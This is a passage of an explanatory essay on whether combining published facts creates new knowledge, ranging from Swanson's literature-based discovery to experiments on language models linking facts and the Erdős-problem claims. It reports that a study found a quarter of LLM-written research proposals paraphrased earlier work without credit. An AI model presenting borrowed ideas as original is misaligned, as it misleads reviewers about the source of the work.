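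A different experiment with rule 30 gave results consistent with this. Finzi and colleagues applied the rule eight times and trained networks to predict the later row from the earlier one, and vice versa. The networks reached the lowest surprisal theoretically possible when predicting the later row, but remained above the minimum when predicting the earlier one.

The researchers then tested order on chess games from the website Lichess. In one version, each game's moves came before the final position of the pieces, so a network could compute the position by following the moves. In the other, the final position came first, so the network had to infer how the players might have reached it. The researchers trained networks with between 1 million and 160 million parameters, using 5 billion tokens.

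The position-first version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared with little computing power, probably because the networks learned only superficial patterns that both versions share.

Finzi and colleagues next took networks of 10 million parameters trained on each version and gave them 50,000 further examples of each of two new tasks. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. The networks trained on position-first data were significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine grades, from a large disadvantage to a large advantage. They had learned something useful for judging positions from the order that was harder to predict.

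Reordering the same material can change what a program learns from it. But the order from which a program learns most may be a poor one for a person following instructions, who usually wants to infer as little as possible. Experiments on people would be needed to show whether a better order helps them.

### Two versions with the same information

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses one-way permutations to compare two versions of the same data. One reader receives a random string X of n bits, and another receives f(X), the string scrambled by the permutation f. Both must then say whether a randomly chosen set of positions in X contains an odd number of ones. If X is 1011 and the set is the first, third and fourth positions, the answer is yes, because all three are ones.

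X and f(X) carry the same n bits of Shannon information. They are also equivalent under Blackwell's theorem, so a reader with unlimited computing power could make every decision equally well with either. A reader limited to fast programs can get the answer from X by counting the ones, which takes time proportional to the length of the string. With only f(X), the same reader can do almost no better than guess, even with every bit of it.

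Soltanalian's proof relies on the Goldreich–Levin theorem from cryptography. According to this theorem, a fast program that could answer such questions noticeably better than chance could also be used to recover X from f(X), which would contradict the assumption that f is one-way. The result therefore assumes that one-way permutations exist, but it applies to every fast program, whatever method the reader uses.

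Turning f(X) back into X is like a faithful translation. It can take a reader with limited computing power from guessing X to knowing it. But no fast program can recover X from an arbitrary f(X), so the answer has to come from someone who already knew X or had enormous computing power. A chatbot's computing power is also limited, so it can save its users only work that it can do itself, that went into its training, or that other people have already done and described.

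Ordinary texts are rarely as hard to understand as a one-way permutation is to invert. A person with a dictionary can eventually read a German manual, for example. Finzi and colleagues prove their results for the extreme gaps in computing effort that cryptographers study, but they think smaller gaps probably matter for machine learning too.

### From learning programs to human readers

The researchers developed V-information and epiplexity for programs that learn, and tested them on such programs. Xu and colleagues mention that decryption helps people as well as machines, but only as an illustration, and they did not measure it. Applying either measure to human readers is therefore an analogy.

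The analogy is enough to show that a text can help someone who already has all its sources, because that requires only that the person cannot work everything out at once. It does not show how much the text helps. Calculating V-information for a person would require specifying every prediction rule that the person could apply. Those rules depend on vocabulary, patience and experience, and they may change while the person reads. Epiplexity depends on a limit on computing steps, and nobody knows what limit would represent a person reading a washing-machine manual for an evening.

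Even for programs, epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues say so, and their chess networks illustrate it. A guide to how pumps, valves and sensors work might teach the owner of a broken washing machine far more than a single line about the drain filter, but she needs that line to get the machine running.

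## Can published facts together contain knowledge that nobody has?

Someone who needs help to factor 8051 learns something that other people already knew. An answer is new in the stricter epistemic sense only if nobody knew it before. Accepted facts can imply something that nobody knows. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s from principles that other mathematicians already accepted. The theorem had always followed from those principles, but nobody had known that it was true.

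### Knowledge spread across a group

Suppose an auction house attributes a portrait to a certain painter. An archivist in Lisbon has a prison record showing that the painter spent all of 1712 in a cell there. An archivist in Antwerp has a letter in which the sitter describes posing for the portrait in Antwerp in June 1712. Together, the two documents prove that the attribution is wrong, but nobody has read both.

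The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses studied this kind of situation in networks of computers. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), they say a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, defines this exactly in terms of possibilities. A person knows a statement if it is true in every possibility she cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every possibility that no member can rule out.

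| Painter in June 1712 | Portrait painted in | Could he have painted it? | Who can rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Lisbon | yes | Antwerp archivist |
| Lisbon | Antwerp | no | nobody |
| Antwerp | Lisbon | no | both archivists |
| Antwerp | Antwerp | yes | Lisbon archivist |

Each archivist must still consider two rows of the table possible, and in one of them the painter could have done the work. Neither has any new reason to doubt the attribution. Only the second row is consistent with both documents, so the two archivists have distributed knowledge that he did not paint the portrait. Like the two logs of the staircase switches, the documents are informative only together.

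Distributed knowledge can be something that nobody knows, even for centuries. A sceptic who says that the truth about the portrait was "already in the archives" is right in the sense that it was distributed knowledge. But no archivist in Europe could have told the auction house what it was.

### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose a curator receives copies of both documents. By the textbook definition, she immediately knows the attribution is wrong, because she can rule out every possibility in which it is right. In practice, she might file the prison record in March and the letter in October and never connect them.

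The definition implies that people know every logical consequence of what they know, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, which nobody has yet worked out. Fagin and Halpern proposed one remedy in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). They separated implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what a person believes, from explicit belief, which includes only the consequences the person is aware of. The curator believes only implicitly that the attribution is wrong.

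The repackaging argument relies on the same assumption if it moves from "this follows from public sources" to "people already knew this". A conclusion can follow from public sources even if nobody has drawn it yet.

### The scandal of deduction

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a sentence by the possibilities that its meaning excludes. Shannon had left out meaning, but their result is like his. The amount of information is the sentence's surprisal, calculated from its logical probability, which is the weighted share of all possibilities in which the sentence is true.

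If the four rows of the table are equally probable, the prison record carries 1 bit of information because it excludes two of them. The letter also carries 1 bit, and the two documents together carry 2 bits because they leave only one row. The statement that the painter did not paint the portrait is true in two rows, so it carries 1 bit on its own. It adds no information for someone who has both documents, because it is true in the one remaining row. The same is true of any valid deduction, because the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true and so can't exclude any case that the premises haven't already excluded.

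The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. If deduction never adds information, it is hard to see why anyone would bother with it, or why Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove. Bar-Hillel and Carnap partly answered this by saying that their theory was about an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. They did not claim that it described what an actual person gains.

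Hintikka tried to measure that gain. A host might want to invite six guests so that no three all know one another and no three are all strangers. This is impossible, but most people have to draw a diagram to see why, and until they do, they must treat the party as possible. Hintikka's surface information accounts only for the contradictions that a reasoner can detect with limited analysis, while his depth information accounts for all of them. Deduction can increase surface information by showing that some apparent possibilities are contradictory, but it cannot change depth information, which an ideal receiver would have from the start.

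Hintikka worked this out for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", by limiting how many individuals a reasoner considers in relation to one another. A deduction is informative if it requires bringing in more of them. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that many arguments use only "and", "or", "if" and "not", and bring in no further individuals, so they remain uninformative on Hintikka's account. Yet such arguments can be extremely hard to check when they contain many statements, and nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

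D'Agostino and Floridi instead looked at what a reasoner has to assume during a deduction. The curator can combine the prison record with the letter without assuming anything, since she actually has all the information she uses. But if a stain on the letter makes it unclear whether the sitter posed in Antwerp or Ghent, she can assume it was Antwerp and conclude that the painter was elsewhere, then assume it was Ghent and reach the same conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi call these temporary assumptions virtual information. The more of them a reasoner must nest inside one another, the deeper the deduction. For any fixed limit on depth, there is a reasonably fast method of finding everything that follows, but the work grows quickly as the limit rises.

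On both accounts, a conclusion can be informative to someone who already has all the premises, which fits the results about readers with limited computing power. The accounts also help explain how a conclusion can remain unknown for years after someone has published the last premise.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, observed that a discovery may survive in published records that nobody now alive has examined. The philosopher Karl Popper (1968) had argued that the contents of books exist more or less independently of people's minds. He imagined a disaster that destroyed all machines and everything people had learned about using them. Civilisation could eventually recover if libraries and the ability to learn from them survived, but that ability would be useless if the libraries were destroyed too.

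Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, turned this idea into a research method. He introduced it in a 1986 essay, and *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), a ten-year update with the same title, explains how it works. If one group of articles shows that some factor A changes a condition of the body, B, and another group shows that B affects a disease, C, then anyone who read both groups could conclude that A might affect C.

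Specialists might never put such facts together, because they tend to read and cite work in their own field. As a literature grows, it splits into specialities that each stay a manageable size, while the number of possible connections between them grows much faster than the number of articles. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore looked for pairs of logically related literatures that did not cite each other and that no other article had cited together.

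They claimed only that nobody had put the connection in print, because a researcher may have thought of it and never written it down. Even its absence from print is hard to establish. Swanson accepts in the 1986 essay that nobody can verify that a search is capable of finding everything relevant to a problem. Adam Shutz quotes the passage in *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*, a university library's blog post.

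### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In people with Raynaud's disease, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in response to cold or emotional upset. Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994), an essay by Science Citation Index founder Eugene Garfield, describes how Swanson researched the disease. He noticed that "blood" was an important subheading for it in an index of medical articles. He then looked for things that influence the blood characteristics common in these patients, and fish oil stood out. He used the citation index to check that no article already linked the two subjects, then read the literature on both to see whether the link was medically defensible.

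*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes the links Swanson found. People with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood, and their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, tend to clump together. Fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid, which reduces the thickness and the clumping. Swanson drew on a few dozen articles about Raynaud's and a few dozen about fish oil, and published the medical argument in 1986. He wrote in *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (1990) that arguments from separate literatures can lead to conclusions that neither supports alone.

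Two years after Swanson's article, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) at Albany Medical College reported a clinical trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew which. They had expected fish oil to help for much the same kind of reason as Swanson, that its fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. In a letter to a journal, Swanson cited their preliminary report as support for his method. The report concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the narrowing of their blood vessels.

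The trial supports the idea less broadly than that suggests. In their full paper, DiGiacomo and his colleagues found the improvement only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. The trial was small, and few other researchers followed up the result. Twenty years later, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a review of treatments for Raynaud's, found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids, which include those in fish oil.

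### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One involves spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which may play a part in migraine attacks. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than twelve groups of medical researchers had reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or an improvement when patients took supplements. These are different kinds of evidence, since people with migraine might have low magnesium that doesn't cause their headaches.

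Unlike fish oil and Raynaud's, magnesium and migraine already had a direct connection in print. Swanson's *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011) describes a 1973 German article in which a doctor named Vosgerau reported that magnesium injections had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Another author had claimed the same success earlier, in six sentences of a book on the pharmacology of magnesium. Other scientists cited Vosgerau's article only twice in its first fifteen years. In 1987, a search of Medline, the main database of medical articles, for titles containing both "migraine" and "magnesium" still returned only his article.

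Swanson had discussed this article and two other neglected ones in 1988. Over the next ten years, other scientists cited the three about 57 times, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. He guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could affect migraine, and that eleven possible explanations were enough to interest them.

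On the strict reading, the idea that magnesium helps with migraine was not new in 1988. At least one person already believed it and had some evidence from ten patients, though without a comparison group that could not establish it. The eleven connections may have been new, and they changed how seriously other researchers took an observation that had been public for years.

### Adding up inconclusive trials

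*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists other forms of undiscovered public knowledge. An article in one field may refute a hypothesis in another, or a problem solved in one field may be analogous to an unsolved problem in another. Several independent tests of the same claim may also be weak individually but convincing together.

A well-known example of the last kind involves streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 randomised trials of intravenous streptokinase in people who had just had a heart attack. Many were too small to be conclusive. Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled them in *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (1992). A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In a cumulative one, researchers add the studies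 in date order and recalculate the estimate after each, which shows what someone could have concluded at the time.

By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The odds ratio was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92. At that ratio, if 20 in 100 patients would die without the drug, about 16 in 100 would die with it. The remaining 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimate and mainly made it more precise.

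Elliott Antman, Lau and colleagues compared the pooled results with textbooks and review articles, and found that most medical experts did not recommend drugs of this type for routine use until the second half of the 1980s. For more than a decade, the published trials had contained good evidence for a conclusion that few doctors were prepared to act on. Someone could have obtained that evidence by collecting the existing trials and doing the arithmetic, without running another trial.

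The streptokinase trials had measured whether patients who received the drug were less likely to die, so pooling their results could justify a conclusion about its effect on survival. But linking the two literatures in the fish oil case could only suggest a conclusion, because none of the published articles had tested it directly.

Pooled results can still be wrong. Lau and his colleagues did their calculation after two very large trials had shown that the drug worked, but someone doing the same calculation in 1973 could not have checked it against those trials. Researchers are more likely to publish small trials with good results than those with disappointing ones. In 1991 Koon Teo and colleagues pooled seven trials of magnesium for heart attacks, with 1,301 patients, and found that it roughly halved the death rate. But ISIS-4, a trial of about 58,000 patients reported in 1995, found that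 magnesium did not reduce deaths.

### From a possible link to knowledge

The main objection to Swanson's examples is that a link drawn from the literature is only a hypothesis, and most such hypotheses are probably false. Swanson and Smalheiser accepted that these links are hypotheses, and wrote that the point of combining two literatures was to draw attention to a connection worth investigating, not to prove it.

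One reason for caution is that A can influence B, and B can influence C, without A having the effect on C that this suggests. For example, exercise raises the pulse, and doctors associate a high pulse with heart disease, but regular exercise protects the heart. Doctors worry about a pulse that stays high at rest, while exercise raises it only temporarily. Such a difference may not be clear from a paper's title or abstract.

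Correlations have the same weakness even when B means the same thing in both literatures. If A and B have a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

Evidence from different links can also conflict. Clinical studies and patient surveys had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it could make patients' mental symptoms worse. Neither finding was enough to establish the drug's overall effect.

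The number of possible pairs is a further difficulty. Swanson estimated in 2011 that the subject headings for diseases and substances in Medline could form over 300 million pairs. He searched for 846 pairs, almost all made up of randomly chosen terms, and found no article for 789 of them. Presumably most of these pairs have no article because the terms are unrelated. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues write in an essay for the OECD that, other things being equal, the more surprising a predicted link is, the less likely it is to be true, while the safest predictions are often too obvious to interest anyone.

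Computers can easily produce candidates but have had trouble picking out the good ones. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish oil discovery with computer-based searches. However, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports an attempt to rank everything that might be connected with each disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's when candidates were ranked by the number of shared relationships, and 1,512th when they were ranked by a measure based on mutual information. Magnesium came 166th and 458th for migraine by the same two measures. The candidates above them were not necessarily false, and Swanson had not found his links by ranking a complete list. But a laboratory working down the list from the top would have tested more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil.

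Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, compared the titles of articles on two subjects and listed the words that appeared in both sets, after removing about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert then had to decide which words pointed to a meaningful connection. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that the main research groups have produced with such methods, some of which researchers have tested and confirmed.

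A hypothesis of this kind becomes knowledge if it is true and someone obtains good enough evidence for it, usually by testing it directly. The less likely the link was at the start, the more evidence it needs. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate links, of which 10 are real, using trials that detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. They will get about 8 true positives and 50 false ones, so a link that passes its trial has only about a 14% chance of being real. If they repeat the trial for every link that passed, about 6 real links and 2 or 3 false ones will pass again, and the chance rises to about 72%. A good medical argument for a link, like Swanson's for fish oil, raises the starting probability and reduces the number of trials needed.

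Some syntheses don't need a new trial. The curator only has to confirm that her two documents are genuine and refer to the same painter and portrait. If they do, the conclusion is as certain as the documents. Someone who pools clinical trials needs no new patients, but has to do the laborious work of finding all the trials, including unpublished ones if possible, and judging how well the researchers conducted them.

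### When the reader cannot check

A chatbot can produce any of these kinds of synthesis, and may phrase them all with the same confidence. To decide whether to believe one, a reader has to check that the sources exist and contain what the chatbot attributes to them, and that the conclusion follows from them. Checking the sources is often easy. For example, someone who asks how often to descale her washing machine can look at the manual and the water company's website. But checking the conclusion may require a specialist. A patient could confirm every published statement about fish oil and blood and still be unable to tell whether together they support using fish oil as a treatment.

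People can gain knowledge from someone else's word even when they cannot check it. Most people know the distance to the moon only because they have read it somewhere reliable. This works if the source is usually right about such matters and the reader has reason to think so. A chatbot's record on well-known facts gives some reason to trust its next answer about a well-known fact. It gives much less reason to trust an unpublished link between facts, because a system that is good at repeating accepted conclusions can still be bad at drawing new ones. The same caution applies to a company's announcement that its AI system has made a discovery, until other people have examined the evidence.

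If a chatbot combines public sources into a statement that nobody has checked, the statement may be original and even true without being anyone's knowledge. It still needs a justification on the weaker reading of the epistemic sense, which requires only that no single source stated it. Sceptics can fairly object when someone calls such a statement a discovery.

An unchecked statement can still be useful. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a guide with a correct belief about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. For the same reason, an unchecked answer can be new in the practical sense, provided that it is correct or that the reader can easily find out when it is not. If a chatbot suggests five causes for a washing machine's fault and only the last is right, the owner can try a fix for each in turn until the machine starts. Someone with Raynaud's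 who tries fish oil will find it harder to tell whether it works, because attacks vary with the weather and a mild month could make a useless supplement seem effective.

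## Do language models combine facts or only repeat them?

Language models both combine facts and repeat them, and a correct answer rarely shows which the model did. An answer that looks like a conclusion may be a sentence from the training text, and outsiders seldom know what texts a company used. Researchers get around this by inventing facts, training a model on them, and asking a question whose answer follows from those facts but appears in no training document.

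### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a geography puzzle. They gave codenames such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 5,000 statements for each city. The statements gave distances and compass directions between the codenamed cities and known ones, such as 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers added small errors to the distances because the model might otherwise have matched them with figures from its original training.

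A person with a globe could solve the puzzle from three exact distances. The first places City 50337 on a circle, the second usually narrows it to two points, and the third rules one of them out. GPT-3.5 had to answer without a globe or any written working. Ten fine-tuned copies named the right city 56% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for a typical food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the copies gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

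No training document linked City 50337 to the name Paris, so the model had to combine many distances with the geography it had learned earlier to identify the city. Its answer was new on the weaker epistemic reading, although the researchers had known it from the start.

Another task used bent coins. Each training document recorded a single toss, and the model had to learn whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability than the others did. For 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin the model had been trained on.

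A third task worked like the staircase light with two switches. Each document stated only whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even, which alone reveals nothing about any one of them. After training on many such documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

Treutlein and colleagues asked whether developers could stop a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every document that states it. Their results suggest that a model might sometimes infer the fact from the remaining documents. But they had designed the training sets so that the hidden facts could be learned, and the models still succeeded unevenly. The models could define simple functions such as x + 14 after training on examples of their output, but struggled with more complicated ones. The researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex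 inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, but size alone may not explain the difference, because OpenAI may also have built the models differently.

### Facts that models fail to connect

Other researchers found failures on much simpler tasks. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented celebrities. They paired names with descriptions at random and always presented each pair in the same order, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. For example, they trained a model on a statement that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". When they gave the model the description and had it supply the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

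The model had stored the fact, since it could still complete the sentence in the original order. It failed at reordering, which is one of the simplest kinds of repackaging. However, if a user pastes the sentence about Barrington into a conversation, an ordinary chatbot can say who directed the film.

Most language models learn by predicting the next word. If the name always comes first in the training text, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which learns partly by filling in missing stretches of text, answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama, which only predicts the next word, answered none correctly. A different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

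Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). These models did far better on reversed questions. The researchers argue that training on more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely even across the whole internet. The reversal curse is therefore a weakness of a common training method, and developers can reduce it.

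It also doesn't affect every kind of fact. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to predict a function's output from its input, and the models could then work backwards from output to input. The researchers suggest this worked because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions. A link between two made-up names is arbitrary, so general knowledge doesn't help a model reverse it.

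Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied questions that require two facts. Suppose one document says that Ada's piano teacher is Boris, and another says that Boris was born in Cork. To say where Ada's piano teacher was born, a model has to identify the teacher as Boris and then recall where Boris was born. The researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts like these. All four recalled the separate facts perfectly. They also answered new two-step questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

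The models failed to connect pairs of facts that they had learned separately in fine-tuning, much like the curator who filed the prison record and the letter months apart and never connected them. But in the geography puzzle, GPT-3.5 linked a codename from fine-tuning with a national dish from its original training, at least when it could choose from a list.

### Written reasoning and documents in the prompt

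Writing out the steps helps because a language model reads its own words as it continues. Once it has written "Ada's piano teacher is Boris", the name Boris is in the text it reads, and it only has to recall where Boris was born. Each step then requires one stored fact instead of two.

A user can also paste documents containing the facts into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Combining facts from the prompt is a different ability from combining facts stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone pasted in the prison record and the letter, the model could compare the two texts without having to recall either.

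Treutlein and colleagues tried this with up to 200 of their training documents and found that GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning, essentially failing three of the five tasks. But they didn't let the model reason in writing, and they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that can take notes on the documents before answering.

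The two abilities also help users in different situations. A model can compare texts in a prompt only if a person or a search program has brought the right texts together, as Don Swanson did with research on fish oil and Raynaud's disease. A model trained on both literatures already has some of each in its weights, so if it can write out its reasoning, a question about one may be enough to make it recall the other.

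Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so the percentages are not limits on 2026 models. Researchers were still asking how dependable the ability is in September 2026, when *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* appeared. Current chatbots can usually reason in writing, and many can search the web, so a model that fails to combine two facts without writing out its reasoning may still combine them for a user.

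### Borrowed ideas in research proposals

A model that can combine sources may not have done so in a particular answer. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copying in 50 research documents written by language models. They asked 13 experts to look for existing work that each document resembled, rather than to judge whether it was novel and feasible, as other researchers had done. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work or borrowed significantly from it.

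Gupta and Pruthi called a document a paraphrase if each part of its proposed method corresponded to a part of an existing one. The documents did not acknowledge their sources, and they passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them. In separate experiments, automated detectors were poor at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied. A program that looks for shared wording can easily miss a method described in new words.

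Asking the experts for the source probably mattered because it encourages reviewers to search. A reviewer who has never come across the earlier paper may otherwise honestly call a copied proposal original. The remaining 76% were still not necessarily original, since the experts may simply not have found enough overlap to put them in either category. The rate of copying may also differ for other kinds of question, because a research proposal, unlike a repair manual, is supposed to contain a new idea.

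### The Erdős claim of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems that people are still working on. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, which sounded as if the model had produced the proofs itself.

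Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes his reply, in which he explained that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. "Open" on his website meant only that he hadn't seen a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. In Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and people at OpenAI, not the model, described them as solutions by GPT-5.

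The announcement was therefore wrong to claim a discovery. The mathematicians who wrote the papers already knew the answers, so they were not new in either epistemic sense. But the case is also a problem for the sceptics' argument. Bloom, a specialist, had collected the literature on these problems for more than two years with a search engine available, and he had missed the papers. GPT-5's answers could therefore be new to him in the practical sense, even though the solutions were in public sources.

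Mathematicians had also found existing solutions to problems listed as open without using AI. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and the end of August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. After October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 more, according to a count started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of this help was a more powerful form of literature search, but in many cases language models combined existing theorems to reach a solution.

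In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions the earlier mistake. This claim held up better. Bloom later called AI solutions to this and two other well-known Erdős problems a turning point, because many mathematicians had published partial results on these problems without fully solving them.

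### Testing models on open problems

Company announcements leave out a good deal even when they are correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises criticisms that Tao made in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often do not say how much computing a result took or how much mathematicians guided the model. It is also often unclear how much of the solution had already been published.

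Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, designed a test to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open on his site in August 2026. He looked for conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

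Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Two other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Epoch gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing. The models had no internet access, but they could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022.

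Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Lowest cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts combined, compared with about $20,000 on the official test. The additional results cannot be compared between models, but they show that the official score of 3% depended partly on the budget.

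Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that for a set of n numbers it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be less than any given fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

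The models cannot have learned these solutions from a published proof if none existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any tested model, which is before any of the problems had a known solution. The test still relies on Bloom to say which problems are open, and he had been wrong about this before. But a forgotten solution is less likely here because mathematicians have given most of the chosen problems a lot of attention in recent decades.

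Such a result is new in the strict epistemic sense, because it is true, a computer has checked the proof, and nobody knew it before. In Shannon's sense it adds nothing to the axioms it follows from, and neither did Fermat's Last Theorem. A sceptic might still ask whether the proof contains any new idea, which Adamczewski and Bloom say is hard to judge. Proofs of open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques in a new way, and even a famous problem may need only a known method with a small change that everyone had missed. They write that experts may need a long time to distinguish a significant new idea from "a repackaging of existing work".

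They had made only a preliminary comparison of the repeated solutions. The two disproofs of problem 1 seemed essentially the same. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument for problem 1 in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He regarded his explanations as placeholders until mathematicians had written full papers.

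By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch can keep using the test by leaving out any problem solved before a new model's training ended. This works only if developers accurately report when training ended.

### Other ways of posing an unsolved problem

In another Epoch test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, models that can search the web must find objects that are hard to find but that a specially written program can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts in the main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* quotes Epoch's report of the first success, on a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. They failed to solve it then and in several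 later attempts, which is good evidence that the answer was not well known, though a web search could in principle have found it in someone else's work.

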